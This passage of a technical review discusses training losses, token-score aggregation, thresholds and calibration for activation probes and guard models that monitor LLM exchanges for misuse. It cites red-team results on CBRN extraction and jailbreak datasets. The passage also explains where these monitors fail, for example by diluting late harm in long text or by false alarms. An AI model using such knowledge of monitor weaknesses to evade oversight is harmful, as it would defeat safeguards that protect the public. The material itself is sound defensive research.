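| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.873 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| **Unweighted average** | | **1.91** | **0.91** |
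| **Weighted average** | | **0.10** | **2.82** |

If the exchange is harmful, the high score at the end means the probe has detected the harm, and the weighted loss barely penalises the earlier low scores. If the exchange is benign, that last score would have wrongly stopped the answer, and the weighted loss is about three times the unweighted one. As in deployment, the probe needs to give a high score at some point in a harmful exchange and low scores throughout a benign one.

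Suppose the harmful exchange shares its first three positions with a benign exchange, whose two remaining logits are both −4. At the third position, where the score is 0.12, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the logit up with a force of 0.88 from the harmful exchange and down with a force of 0.12 from the benign one, so the logit rises. With the weights (treated as constants), the upward push shrinks to 0.005 and the downward push to 0.067, so the logit falls. The weighting only works once the probe can already recognise some of the harm, because at the start of training all logits are similar, so all positions get similar weights and the loss behaves like ordinary cross-entropy.

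Weights that grew with the absolute value of $\bar z_j$, rather than with $\bar z_j$ itself, would also emphasise confident "harmless" scores, and so would penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless.

In deployment, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. The system then stores one number instead of the last 16 logits. They didn't try training with the moving average, so the smoothing in deployment differs slightly from the smoothing used in training.

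### What changing the loss achieved

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. The researchers set each version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then counted the attacks that still succeeded.

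The version with neither change let the most attacks through. Smoothing and weighting each helped alone, but combining them worked best and also beat the cumulative-maximum loss and its annealed version. The best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and both shorter and much longer windows did worse.

Every version refused the same share of WildChat, so the better ones can't have done better simply by flagging more ordinary conversations. The loss changed how the probe ranked attacks relative to harmless exchanges, which changing the threshold can't do. All the versions used binary cross-entropy, so a developer who chooses it still has to decide which tokens to count and how much weight to give them. The experiment doesn't compare cross-entropy with a loss aimed at F1 or precision.

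The test has two weaknesses. It counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user had already received most of the answer, so the results may understate how often attacks succeed. The refusal rate was also held fixed only on ordinary conversations from WildChat, where legitimate biology questions are rare, so a loss that caught more attacks by flagging more of these questions could look like a pure improvement.

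In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a follow-up with several Anthropic co-authors, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that softmax weighting contributes to false alarms of this kind by letting a few technical terms decide the verdict. The false alarms persisted even though Cunningham and colleagues had trained on plenty of benign scientific text, so He and colleagues attribute them to the loss as well as the data. Their loss averages the eight highest window logits in an exchange and applies cross-entropy to that average. For benign exchanges, it adds a penalty when the suspicious windows have very uneven logits.

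On open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, their loss raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% relative to strong streaming baselines. But that false positive rate is ten times the one in Anthropic's test, and the gains over the earlier loss were small on more general high-stakes conversations. It's also unclear why the method works. As the formula is written, the eight windows can overlap, and any single token lies inside 16 windows, so one extreme token could account for all eight.

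### Labelling where the harm begins

Better labels could prevent the problem. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a teacher model reads each unsafe answer and marks where the unsafe content starts. The classifier then trains on the last token and on positions sampled at random from the answer. If the teacher can't find a starting point, the sampled positions are labeled "safe" and only the last token is labeled "unsafe". The sampled positions together have the same weight as the last token, so the answer's overall label doesn't lose influence when the answer is long.

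Token-level labels are hard to get right, because a word that is harmless in isolation can complete a dangerous instruction. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) criticises an earlier dataset in which a language model labelled sentences and the content words in harmful sentences were then marked as harmful. The report's own benchmark labels the answer as it grows, one sentence at a time, and records when it first becomes unsafe. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues against using token labels, because they are expensive and lead to overfitting. It claims that the activations of guard models trained on complete texts already contain token-level warning signs, which a developer can read out without further training.

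Common test sets can't easily settle this dispute. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token. A guard can do well on them by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, and they contain few of the harmful answers that start harmlessly, which make streaming difficult.

### From token scores to one verdict

When a classifier reads only the prompt, all the tokens are there at once, but it still has to turn many token scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on requests for help with cyberattacks. With $v_j$ for the score of token $j$, the main ones are:

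| Method | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j$ |
| Attention-weighted mean | $\sum_j e^{r_j} v_j \,\big/\, \sum_j e^{r_j}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j v_j$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest attention-weighted mean over any 10 consecutive tokens |

For each token, the probe also learns to compute a second number, the relevance $r_j$, which lets it give more weight to the informative parts of a prompt. In every probe except the simple mean probe, a small neural network first transforms the activations, and the probe then adds up the results of several "heads", each with its own learned weights. An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), had tested the maximum of plain rolling means and a softmax probe. The softmax probe resembles the loss of Cunningham and colleagues, but it uses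 the softmax to combine token scores into one score rather than to weight the losses.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and chose the thresholds on short text. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, which they made by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

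| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long text | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum, trained with a maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |

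The attention probe and the rolling-means probe look almost equally good on short attacks, but on long attacks the attention probe is nearly useless while the rolling-means probe still works.

The mean fails because it dilutes the evidence. If a harmful request of 200 tokens raises each of its token scores by 10, it raises the mean over 900,000 tokens by only about 0.002. Attention can in principle avoid this, but the relevance scores then have to be far more extreme. For the 200 harmful tokens to get half of the total weight in a prompt of 2,000 tokens, their relevance has to exceed that of the other tokens by about 2.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the gap has to be about 8.4, and a probe that has seen only short prompts has had no reason to learn such a gap. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes flag too much on long text, but their results show the opposite.)

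Training the attention probe on long text fixes it, so the architecture is capable enough. But this also made training 22 times as expensive, so a probe that generalises from short text is attractive.

### Why a maximum drifts with length

A maximum doesn't dilute anything, but it gives every extra token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each token of a benign text crosses the threshold with probability $q$, independently of the others, the false positive rate for $n$ tokens is

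$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With the same classifier and threshold, and $q$ at one in a million, it is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and about 59% for 900,000.

Real tokens aren't independent, and the results of Kramár and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their probe flagged 1.88% of short benign prompts and 43.97% of benign prompts with 900,000 tokens. If tokens were independent, the second rate would mean that each token had about a 0.64 in a million chance of crossing the threshold, and even a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have a false positive rate of only 0.6%. False alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of text, so the false positive rate grows more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

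Averaging over a few tokens before taking the maximum keeps most of the maximum's sensitivity and removes many of the isolated spikes. The rolling-means probe flagged 0.7% of short benign prompts and 1.23% of long ones. Using the same rule in training and deployment also seems to help. The probe trained with a maximum flagged far fewer long benign prompts than the one trained with attention and switched to a maximum afterwards. But matching the rules doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, because a version with 20 heads instead of 10 was also trained with a maximum and flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

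Kramár and colleagues leave monitoring of the model's answers to future work, but they do show that an attention probe could run cheaply during an answer. After each token, the system updates the weighted mean $A$ with

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n),$$

where $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far. Each head needs to store only two numbers, the mean and the logarithm of the total weight. But as the answer grows, a typical new token gets a smaller and smaller share, so harm that appears late is diluted in the same way as in a long prompt.

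Streaming also makes the decision depend on the maximum score again, whatever method produces the individual scores, because the system stops the answer at the first score above the threshold. *SentGuard* (2026) therefore counts a streaming false positive whenever a guard flags a safe answer at any point, which is stricter than judging the finished answer once. In tests of *Kelp* (2025), a streaming detector that reads a model's activations, the false positive rate on safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B to WildGuard prompts was 3.0% for completed answers and 8.4% when any token could trigger a flag.

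Those figures come from *TRACE*, a paper about a rival detector that has nothing to do with the benchmark of the same name. Its detector gives each token a risk $q_j$ and accumulates the risks into

$$R_j = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{j}(1-q_i).$$

One part of the training loss applies cross-entropy to the accumulated risk at the last token, so it doesn't push the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5. On the same answers, this detector's false positive rate rose only from 3.2% to 3.6%. But the accumulated risk can never fall, so a constant risk of 0.001 per token would take it past the detector's threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens, even if the text were harmless. On S-Eval, the other dataset in the comparison, most of both detectors' false positives were among the longest fifth of safe answers.

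A threshold that rarely flags benign short answers can therefore be too low for long ones. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their ablation to at most 20,000 tokens. If tokens were independent, a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% on 1,000-token answers would flag about 2% of benign 20,000-token answers.

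## If the scores were true probabilities, would the training objective matter?

If a classifier scored every exchange with the true probability that it is harmful, a developer could meet any of the usual goals, from the lowest total cost to the highest F1, just by moving the threshold. Training with a loss designed for one of those goals would not help. Cross-entropy produces such scores if the classifier is flexible enough and learns from unlimited examples of the traffic it will screen. Real classifiers have limited flexibility and limited examples, and their training data differs from the traffic they screen, so the training objective can matter.

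### Why cross-entropy leads to the true probability

Let $\eta$ be the harmful share of a group of exchanges that look the same to the classifier. This share can lie well between 0 and 1 even if every label is correct, because the text may leave out the fact that decides the label, such as whether a penetration tester has the owner's permission. As the gradient of cross-entropy showed, training pulls the group's score towards $\eta$, so the average loss is lowest when the score equals $\eta$. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. If 30% of the exchanges are harmful, a score of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and an overconfident 0.05 gives 0.93.

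### The best threshold for each goal

#### Costs per error

Suppose a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a miss costs $c_{FN}$ and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an exchange then has an expected cost of $(1-\eta)\,c_{FP}$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $\eta\, c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$\eta > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, so the developer should flag some exchanges that are very probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

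Correct decisions can have costs too, and Elkan warns that it is easy to mistakenly measure the four outcomes from different baselines. For instance, when people review every flag, a correct flag takes as much of their time as a false alarm. If a review costs $r$ and prevents a harm of size $h$ whenever the exchange is harmful, flagging costs $r$ whether or not the exchange is harmful, and letting it pass costs $\eta h$ on average, so the threshold is $r/h$.

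#### F1

F1 has no explicit costs, but the best threshold still follows from a short argument. One can write F1 as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{number flagged} + \text{number harmful}}.$$

If the developer flags another $m$ exchanges, each with probability $\eta$ of being harmful, the numerator of F1 grows by $2m\eta$ on average and the denominator by $m$. For a small group, this raises F1 only if $2\eta$ is larger than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve.

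The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve, so it never exceeds 0.5. With a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, which is what a developer would choose if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With a best F1 of 0.2, it is 0.1, as if a miss were nine times as bad. This is an odd way to set a policy, because a missed weapons recipe does the same harm in both cases.

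The extreme case is a classifier that can't tell exchanges apart and gives them all the base rate as their score. Lipton and colleagues show that it maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. They also found that this matters in practice when assigning 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles, because maximising the average F1 across labels means assigning rare labels frequently if the useful features for those labels are missing.

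The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other traffic. An exchange with a 0.1 probability of misuse can be worth flagging if it is the most suspicious one in a batch. But if all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same exchange should pass.

#### A cap on the false positive rate

A developer who caps the FPR wants as much recall as possible for that amount of false alarms. Flagging a group of similar exchanges adds some recall and some FPR, and the amount of recall per unit of FPR is the likelihood ratio

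$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})} = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \Big/ \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. It makes sense to flag the exchanges with the highest ratio first and continue until the FPR reaches the cap. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, proves that no other rule gets more recall at the same FPR. Since $\pi$ is the same for every exchange, ranking by $\Lambda$ is equivalent to ranking by $\eta$, and the best rule is again a threshold on the probability of harm. The same ranking also gives the highest precision at a fixed recall, because it reaches the required number of harmful exchanges with the fewest false alarms.

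Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, around this ratio. It hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely they are, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit. They train the model with binary cross-entropy, plus a term that rewards reconstructing the text under the correct label. If both likelihoods were exact, a threshold on this logit would be the Neyman-Pearson test.

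#### Other ratio measures

Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, cover all these measures except the capped ones with a single formula. Let $TP$ be the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged, and let $\gamma$ be the flag rate. Many measures have the form

$$M = \frac{a_0 + a_1\,TP + a_2\,\gamma}{b_0 + b_1\,TP + b_2\,\gamma}.$$

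If $M^*$ is the best achievable value and $a_1 > b_1 M^*$, the best rule is to flag an exchange when

$$\eta > \frac{b_2 M^* - a_2}{a_1 - b_1 M^*}.$$

For F1, $a_1 = 2$, $b_0 = \pi$, $b_2 = 1$ and the other constants are zero, which again gives a threshold of $M^*/2$. For accuracy the threshold is 0.5, and for the average of recall and one minus the FPR it is the base rate. For recall alone the threshold is 0, so the best rule flags everything. For precision alone it is the best achievable precision, so the best rule flags only the most certain cases. Koyejo and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data with ten possible inputs by trying all 1,024 ways to classify them.

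They also prove that a simple procedure approaches the best achievable value of the measure as the data grow, provided that the classifier's scores approach the true probabilities. The developer trains the classifier with a loss such as cross-entropy on one part of the data, then picks the threshold with the best value of the measure on the other part. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that for F1 and related measures, the scores only need to put exchanges in the same order as the true probabilities would.

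#### One score with three thresholds

Suppose a classifier sorts 10,520 exchanges into four groups and scores each exchange with its true probability of harm. The groups contain 20 exchanges at 0.9, 100 at 0.3, 400 at 0.05 and 10,000 at 0.001, so 78 exchanges are harmful. The last column of the table uses a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 30 for a miss.

| Lowest probability flagged | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | FPR | F1 | Total cost |
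|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.37 | 1,802 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 72 | 0.69% | 0.48 | 972 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 452 | 4.3% | 0.23 | 752 |

A developer who caps the FPR at 0.1% should flag only the top group. To maximise F1, they should add the group at 0.3, since 0.3 is above half the best F1 (0.24). To minimise the total cost, they should also add the group at 0.05, since the cost threshold is 1/31, or about 0.03. None of these changes requires retraining.

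### Why 0.5 is rarely the right threshold

If the scores were true probabilities, 0.5 would be the best threshold when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For serious misuse, a miss is usually much worse, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But most misuse classifiers learn from data in which about half the exchanges are harmful, so their scores are far too high for real traffic, which is a reason to raise it.

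The correction for the base rate is simplest in terms of odds. If $p$ is the correct probability when a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, and that share changes to $\pi'$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in balanced training data, but 1 to 9,999 when one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The corrected odds are therefore 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 9.2 from every exchange's score.

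The two effects combine. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the true probability is 0.01, which corresponds to about 0.99 on the scores of a classifier trained on balanced data. A threshold of 0.5 on those scores would be right only if a miss were about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Some developers might accept that ratio when screening for help with biological weapons, but hardly any would when screening for rude jokes.

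A developer can also keep the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data to suit it. Under Elkan's formula, a developer who wants the effect of a 0.01 threshold would keep only one in 99 benign training examples. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold instead. For a misuse classifier, discarding that many benign examples would also remove most of the hard negatives.

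The correction assumes that only the share of harmful exchanges changes, while the mix of exchanges within the harmful and benign classes stays the same. This assumption fails for misuse classifiers because their developers deliberately add hard negatives and often generate harmful examples with a language model. The corrected 1% is therefore a rough guide. A developer who sets the threshold by measuring the FPR on real traffic doesn't need the correction, because it changes every score but not their order.

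### Calibration and ranking

Scores are well calibrated if they match the actual rates of harm, so that 30% of the exchanges scored 0.3 are harmful, for example. They rank well if harmful exchanges tend to score higher than benign ones. True probabilities do both as well as the available information allows, but a real classifier can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a classifier that gives every exchange the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for screening, because harmful and benign exchanges get the same score.

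The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. If a classifier is right 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, that bin has a gap of 15 points.

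Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, which the developer chooses by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data:

$$p = \sigma(z/T).$$

With a temperature of 3, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.68. The order of the exchanges stays the same, so the ROC curve does too. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so decisions at that threshold don't change. A developer with a threshold of 0.9 would have to lower it to 0.68 to flag the same exchanges.

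Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration and still leave it with a high error rate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. All six were overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.62. Using one temperature per model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign items and OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking even before scaling, so low calibration error is a poor reason to choose a monitor.

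Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance between false alarms and misses, but that is only true if the threshold stays at 0.5. His models output probabilities, so a developer could raise the threshold for Llama and lower it for OLMo. The useful comparison would then be between their ROC curves.

A change to a classifier's input can improve its ranking while worsening its calibration. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) asked a model called Laya for the probability that each of 3,689 social media posts was unsafe. Adding five similar posts with their correct labels to the input raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from 0.658 to 0.723. But accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 62% to 51%, and the mean squared error of the probabilities rose from 0.313 to 0.447. The examples would probably help with a better threshold,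 but someone who looked only at accuracy at 0.5 would discard them.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They calculated the scores from the probabilities of the verdict words. For models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, most predictions had confidence above 90%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge).

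Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so its verdicts were mostly right but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Calibration on answers to these prompts also depended on which model had written them. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. A threshold that relies on these probabilities could stop working when the developer upgrades the assistant.

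One cause is that guards may classify the wrong part of the exchange. Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a single space, which can't be harmful, and asked the guards to classify only the answer. Llama Guard 3 still largely classified the prompt, giving "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

Temperature scaling helped much less here than in Hu's tests. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the others. The first Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while MD-Judge's ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu fitted and tested his temperatures on random halves of the same pool of items. A single temperature therefore seems to work well on data like the data it was fitted on, but to carry over poorly to new data.

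They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures how the guard scores an empty input and rescales the other scores to cancel that bias. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change verdicts. On prompts, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for most guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers, it often made calibration much worse.

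Some later guards are better calibrated:

| Guard | Reported ECE |
|---|---|
| WildGuard on prompts, Liu and colleagues | 14.4% |
| Four guards on average, without known overlap with training data, Hu | about 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, Lek and colleagues | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues | 8.8% |

These figures come from different test sets, so only the last two are directly comparable. ECE also depends on the share of harmful items and on what the annotators counted as harmful, so part of the apparent error can be a disagreement about policy.

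The comparison by Lek and colleagues shows how easily calibration and ranking get mixed up. At a threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9%, against 82.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking across all thresholds, at 94.1% against 92.7%. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard led by five points on this measure but trailed by almost nine on F1. LLaDA-Guard is more convenient for someone who can't tune a threshold, but Qwen3Guard might be the better choice for someone who can.

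*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be more robust to changes in wording cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one dataset. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards. Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated before and after this training, which suggests that calibration depends a good deal on the original training.

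Reasoning before the verdict can push scores to 0 or 1, and no temperature can separate exchanges that share a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that writes only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the FPR was limited to 1%.

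### Where the equivalence breaks down

Poor calibration alone does not justify changing the training objective, because a developer can move the threshold. Poor ranking near the threshold is more serious, and a classifier can have this problem even if its cross-entropy is low.

Take 10 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, and two models that a developer might choose between.

| | Model A | Model B |
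|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful exchanges | all 0.2 | 6 at 0.9, 4 at 0.01 |
| Scores of benign exchanges | 20 at 0.3, 980 at 0.001 | all 0.01 |
| Total cross-entropy | 24.2 | 29.1 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Recall with FPR capped at 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Best F1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model A has the lower cross-entropy and the higher AUROC, but with the FPR capped at 1% it is useless. The cap allows 10 false alarms, and 20 benign exchanges have higher scores than any harmful one. Model B catches six harmful exchanges without a single false alarm. (With model A, a developer could flag a random half of the 30 highest-scored exchanges, which would catch five harmful ones on average and still respect the cap on average.)

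The four harmful exchanges that model B confidently scores as harmless contribute 18.4 of its total cross-entropy of 29.1, although they count as just four misses when measuring recall. Model A's 20 false alarms contribute only 7.1 to its cross-entropy. If training lowered their scores from 0.3 to 0.19, recall at the cap would rise from 0% to 100%, but total cross-entropy would fall by 2.9, a small change compared with how much the improvement matters to the developer.

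Recalibrating the scores wouldn't reveal the problem either. The best adjustment that never reverses the order of two exchanges lowers model A's cross-entropy to about 19 and model B's to about 26, so A still looks better. When neither model's scores are the true probabilities, the best model can depend on the goal, and B isn't better for every goal. If the developer allows an FPR of 2%, A catches all the misuse and B still catches 60%. If a miss counts more than five times as much as a false alarm, A also has the lower weighted error total.

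#### Limited capacity

A perfect classifier would beat both models on every measure, including cross-entropy. The conflict arises only if the classifier is too simple to represent the true probabilities. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) gives an example using Galaxy, an artificial dataset designed so that the true probability doesn't follow straight lines. The best achievable F1 was 67.5%. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, reached only 56.5%, even though the experiment used 100,000 examples. Two kinds of support vector machine, another family of classifiers, reached the optimum once their thresholds were tuned. One of them weighted the two types of error differently. Without tuned thresholds, the best result was 58.0%.

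So the training objective can matter even with plenty of data, but tuning the threshold mattered too. A more flexible classifier trained with cross-entropy might also have solved the problem. A metric-targeted loss therefore seems most likely to help with linear activation probes, since a fine-tuned guard model can represent much more complicated boundaries.

#### Finite data

A large guard model, by contrast, may be flexible enough to separate all its training examples. If it does, doubling every logit always lowers the training loss, so training can push scores towards 0 and 1 even when similar new exchanges would be ambiguous. This contributes to overconfidence, which dividing the logits by a temperature can correct as long as the model still ranks exchanges correctly.

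Low false positive rates make finite data a bigger problem. If a developer has 100,000 benign examples and caps the false positive rate at 0.1%, the threshold depends on the 100 benign examples with the highest scores. The other 99,900 can dominate the average cross-entropy while providing little information about the ranking near the threshold. A loss that concentrates on those 100 would match the developer's goal more closely, but the classifier would learn from far fewer examples and might overfit them. Even with perfect scores, the developer would have to estimate the threshold from a sample.

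#### Distribution shift

New kinds of traffic can change the true probability that a given text is harmful. If a classifier has learnt that a certain laboratory term signals harm, and a popular course then starts teaching that term, students' questions may score higher than real attacks. A base-rate correction would lower all these scores but keep their order, so the students' questions would still score higher.

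Adding a second model to judge the first doesn't avoid the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets held out from training, even the best-calibrated combination had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. A metric-targeted loss has the same problem, because it would optimise F1 or recall on the same outdated examples.

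## How do losses aimed at F1 or at precision for a fixed recall work?

A metric-targeted loss can only approximate the measure that counts in deployment, because F1 and precision themselves give training nothing to work with.

### Why developers can't train on F1 directly

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a benign exchange scores 0.95. If a training step lowers the score to 0.94, the exchange is still a false alarm and F1 stays the same. F1 depends on counts of decisions, which change only when a score crosses the threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not indicate which way to change the classifier's parameters.

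Unlike cross-entropy, F1 also doesn't split into one term per exchange. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges with no false alarms, its F1 is 0.947, and one false alarm lowers that by 0.005. If there is only one harmful exchange and the classifier catches it, one false alarm lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. How much an error lowers F1 depends on all the other decisions, so a small batch of exchanges isn't enough to determine the error's effect overall. Precision has the same problem, but recall and the FPR don't, because the labels fix their denominators. Some of the methods below use this fact.

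### Soft F1

The usual way to get a gradient is to replace each decision with the classifier's score. A harmful exchange with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false negative, while a benign one with the same score counts as 0.7 of a false positive. *Deep F-measure Maximization for End-to-End Speech Understanding* (2020) and *AMU-EURANOVA at CASE 2021 Task 1* (2021), which is about labelling words in text, both use these soft counts.

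With $n_+$ for the number of harmful exchanges, soft F1 is

$$F = \frac{2\sum_i y_i p_i}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_i p_i + n_+,$$

and the loss is $1 - F$. Differentiating $F$ with respect to one score gives $(2y_i - F)/D$, and the slope of the sigmoid adds a factor of $p_i(1-p_i)$, so

$$\frac{\partial (1-F)}{\partial z_i} = -\,\frac{2y_i - F}{D}\; p_i(1-p_i).$$

In the first factor, the average of $2y_i - F$ over a group of exchanges that look the same to the classifier is $2\eta - F$, where $\eta$ is the harmful share of the group. Training therefore raises the group's score if $\eta$ is above $F/2$ and lowers it otherwise. This is the same rule as the best threshold for F1, which is half the F1 itself, but applied during training. *sigmoidF1* (2021), a loss for assigning several labels to one item, describes the threshold as implicitly defined at training time.

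Soft F1 can identify the model with the higher best F1 when cross-entropy doesn't. In the earlier example with 10 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, model A had the lower cross-entropy, but model B had the higher best F1 (0.75 against 0.50). B also has the higher soft F1 (0.43 against 0.21). B's soft F1 is far below its best F1 because B gives all 1,000 benign exchanges a score of 0.01. Soft F1 counts these as ten false alarms, although B wouldn't flag any of them at a sensible threshold.

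#### Confident mistakes get almost no gradient

The second factor, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. Cross-entropy's gradient doesn't have this factor because the loss's slope cancels the sigmoid's. The table shows how hard each loss pushes up the logit of a harmful exchange, without the factor $(2-F)/D$, which is the same for all harmful exchanges.

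| Score of a harmful exchange | Push from cross-entropy | Push from soft F1 (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit is about twice as large for a harmful exchange scored 0.01 as for one scored 0.5, but under soft F1 it is only about a twenty-fifth as large. So if the classifier treats some type of attack as harmless, soft F1 will hardly correct the mistake, however many examples of the attack the training set contains.

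This can be an advantage when labels are noisy. An innocent question mislabelled "harmful" has a strong effect on cross-entropy and almost none on soft F1. A loss can also lie between cross-entropy and soft F1. *A surrogate loss function for optimization of $F_\beta$ score in binary classification* (2021) builds a loss that approximates the gradient of the F-score. According to *AnyLoss* (2024), the result has a form similar to binary cross-entropy. The 2021 paper also proposes a version with an adjustable parameter that moves the loss between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. Like soft F1, the mean absolute error is weak on confident mistakes and tolerates wrong labels.

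### Separate prices for misses and false alarms

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, but the Tversky index has a separate price for each:

$$T = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP + \beta\,FN}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ it equals F1. A higher $\beta$ makes misses more expensive, and a higher $\alpha$ does the same for false alarms. Soft counts turn $1 - T$ into a loss, and the same derivation as before shows that training raises the score of a group if

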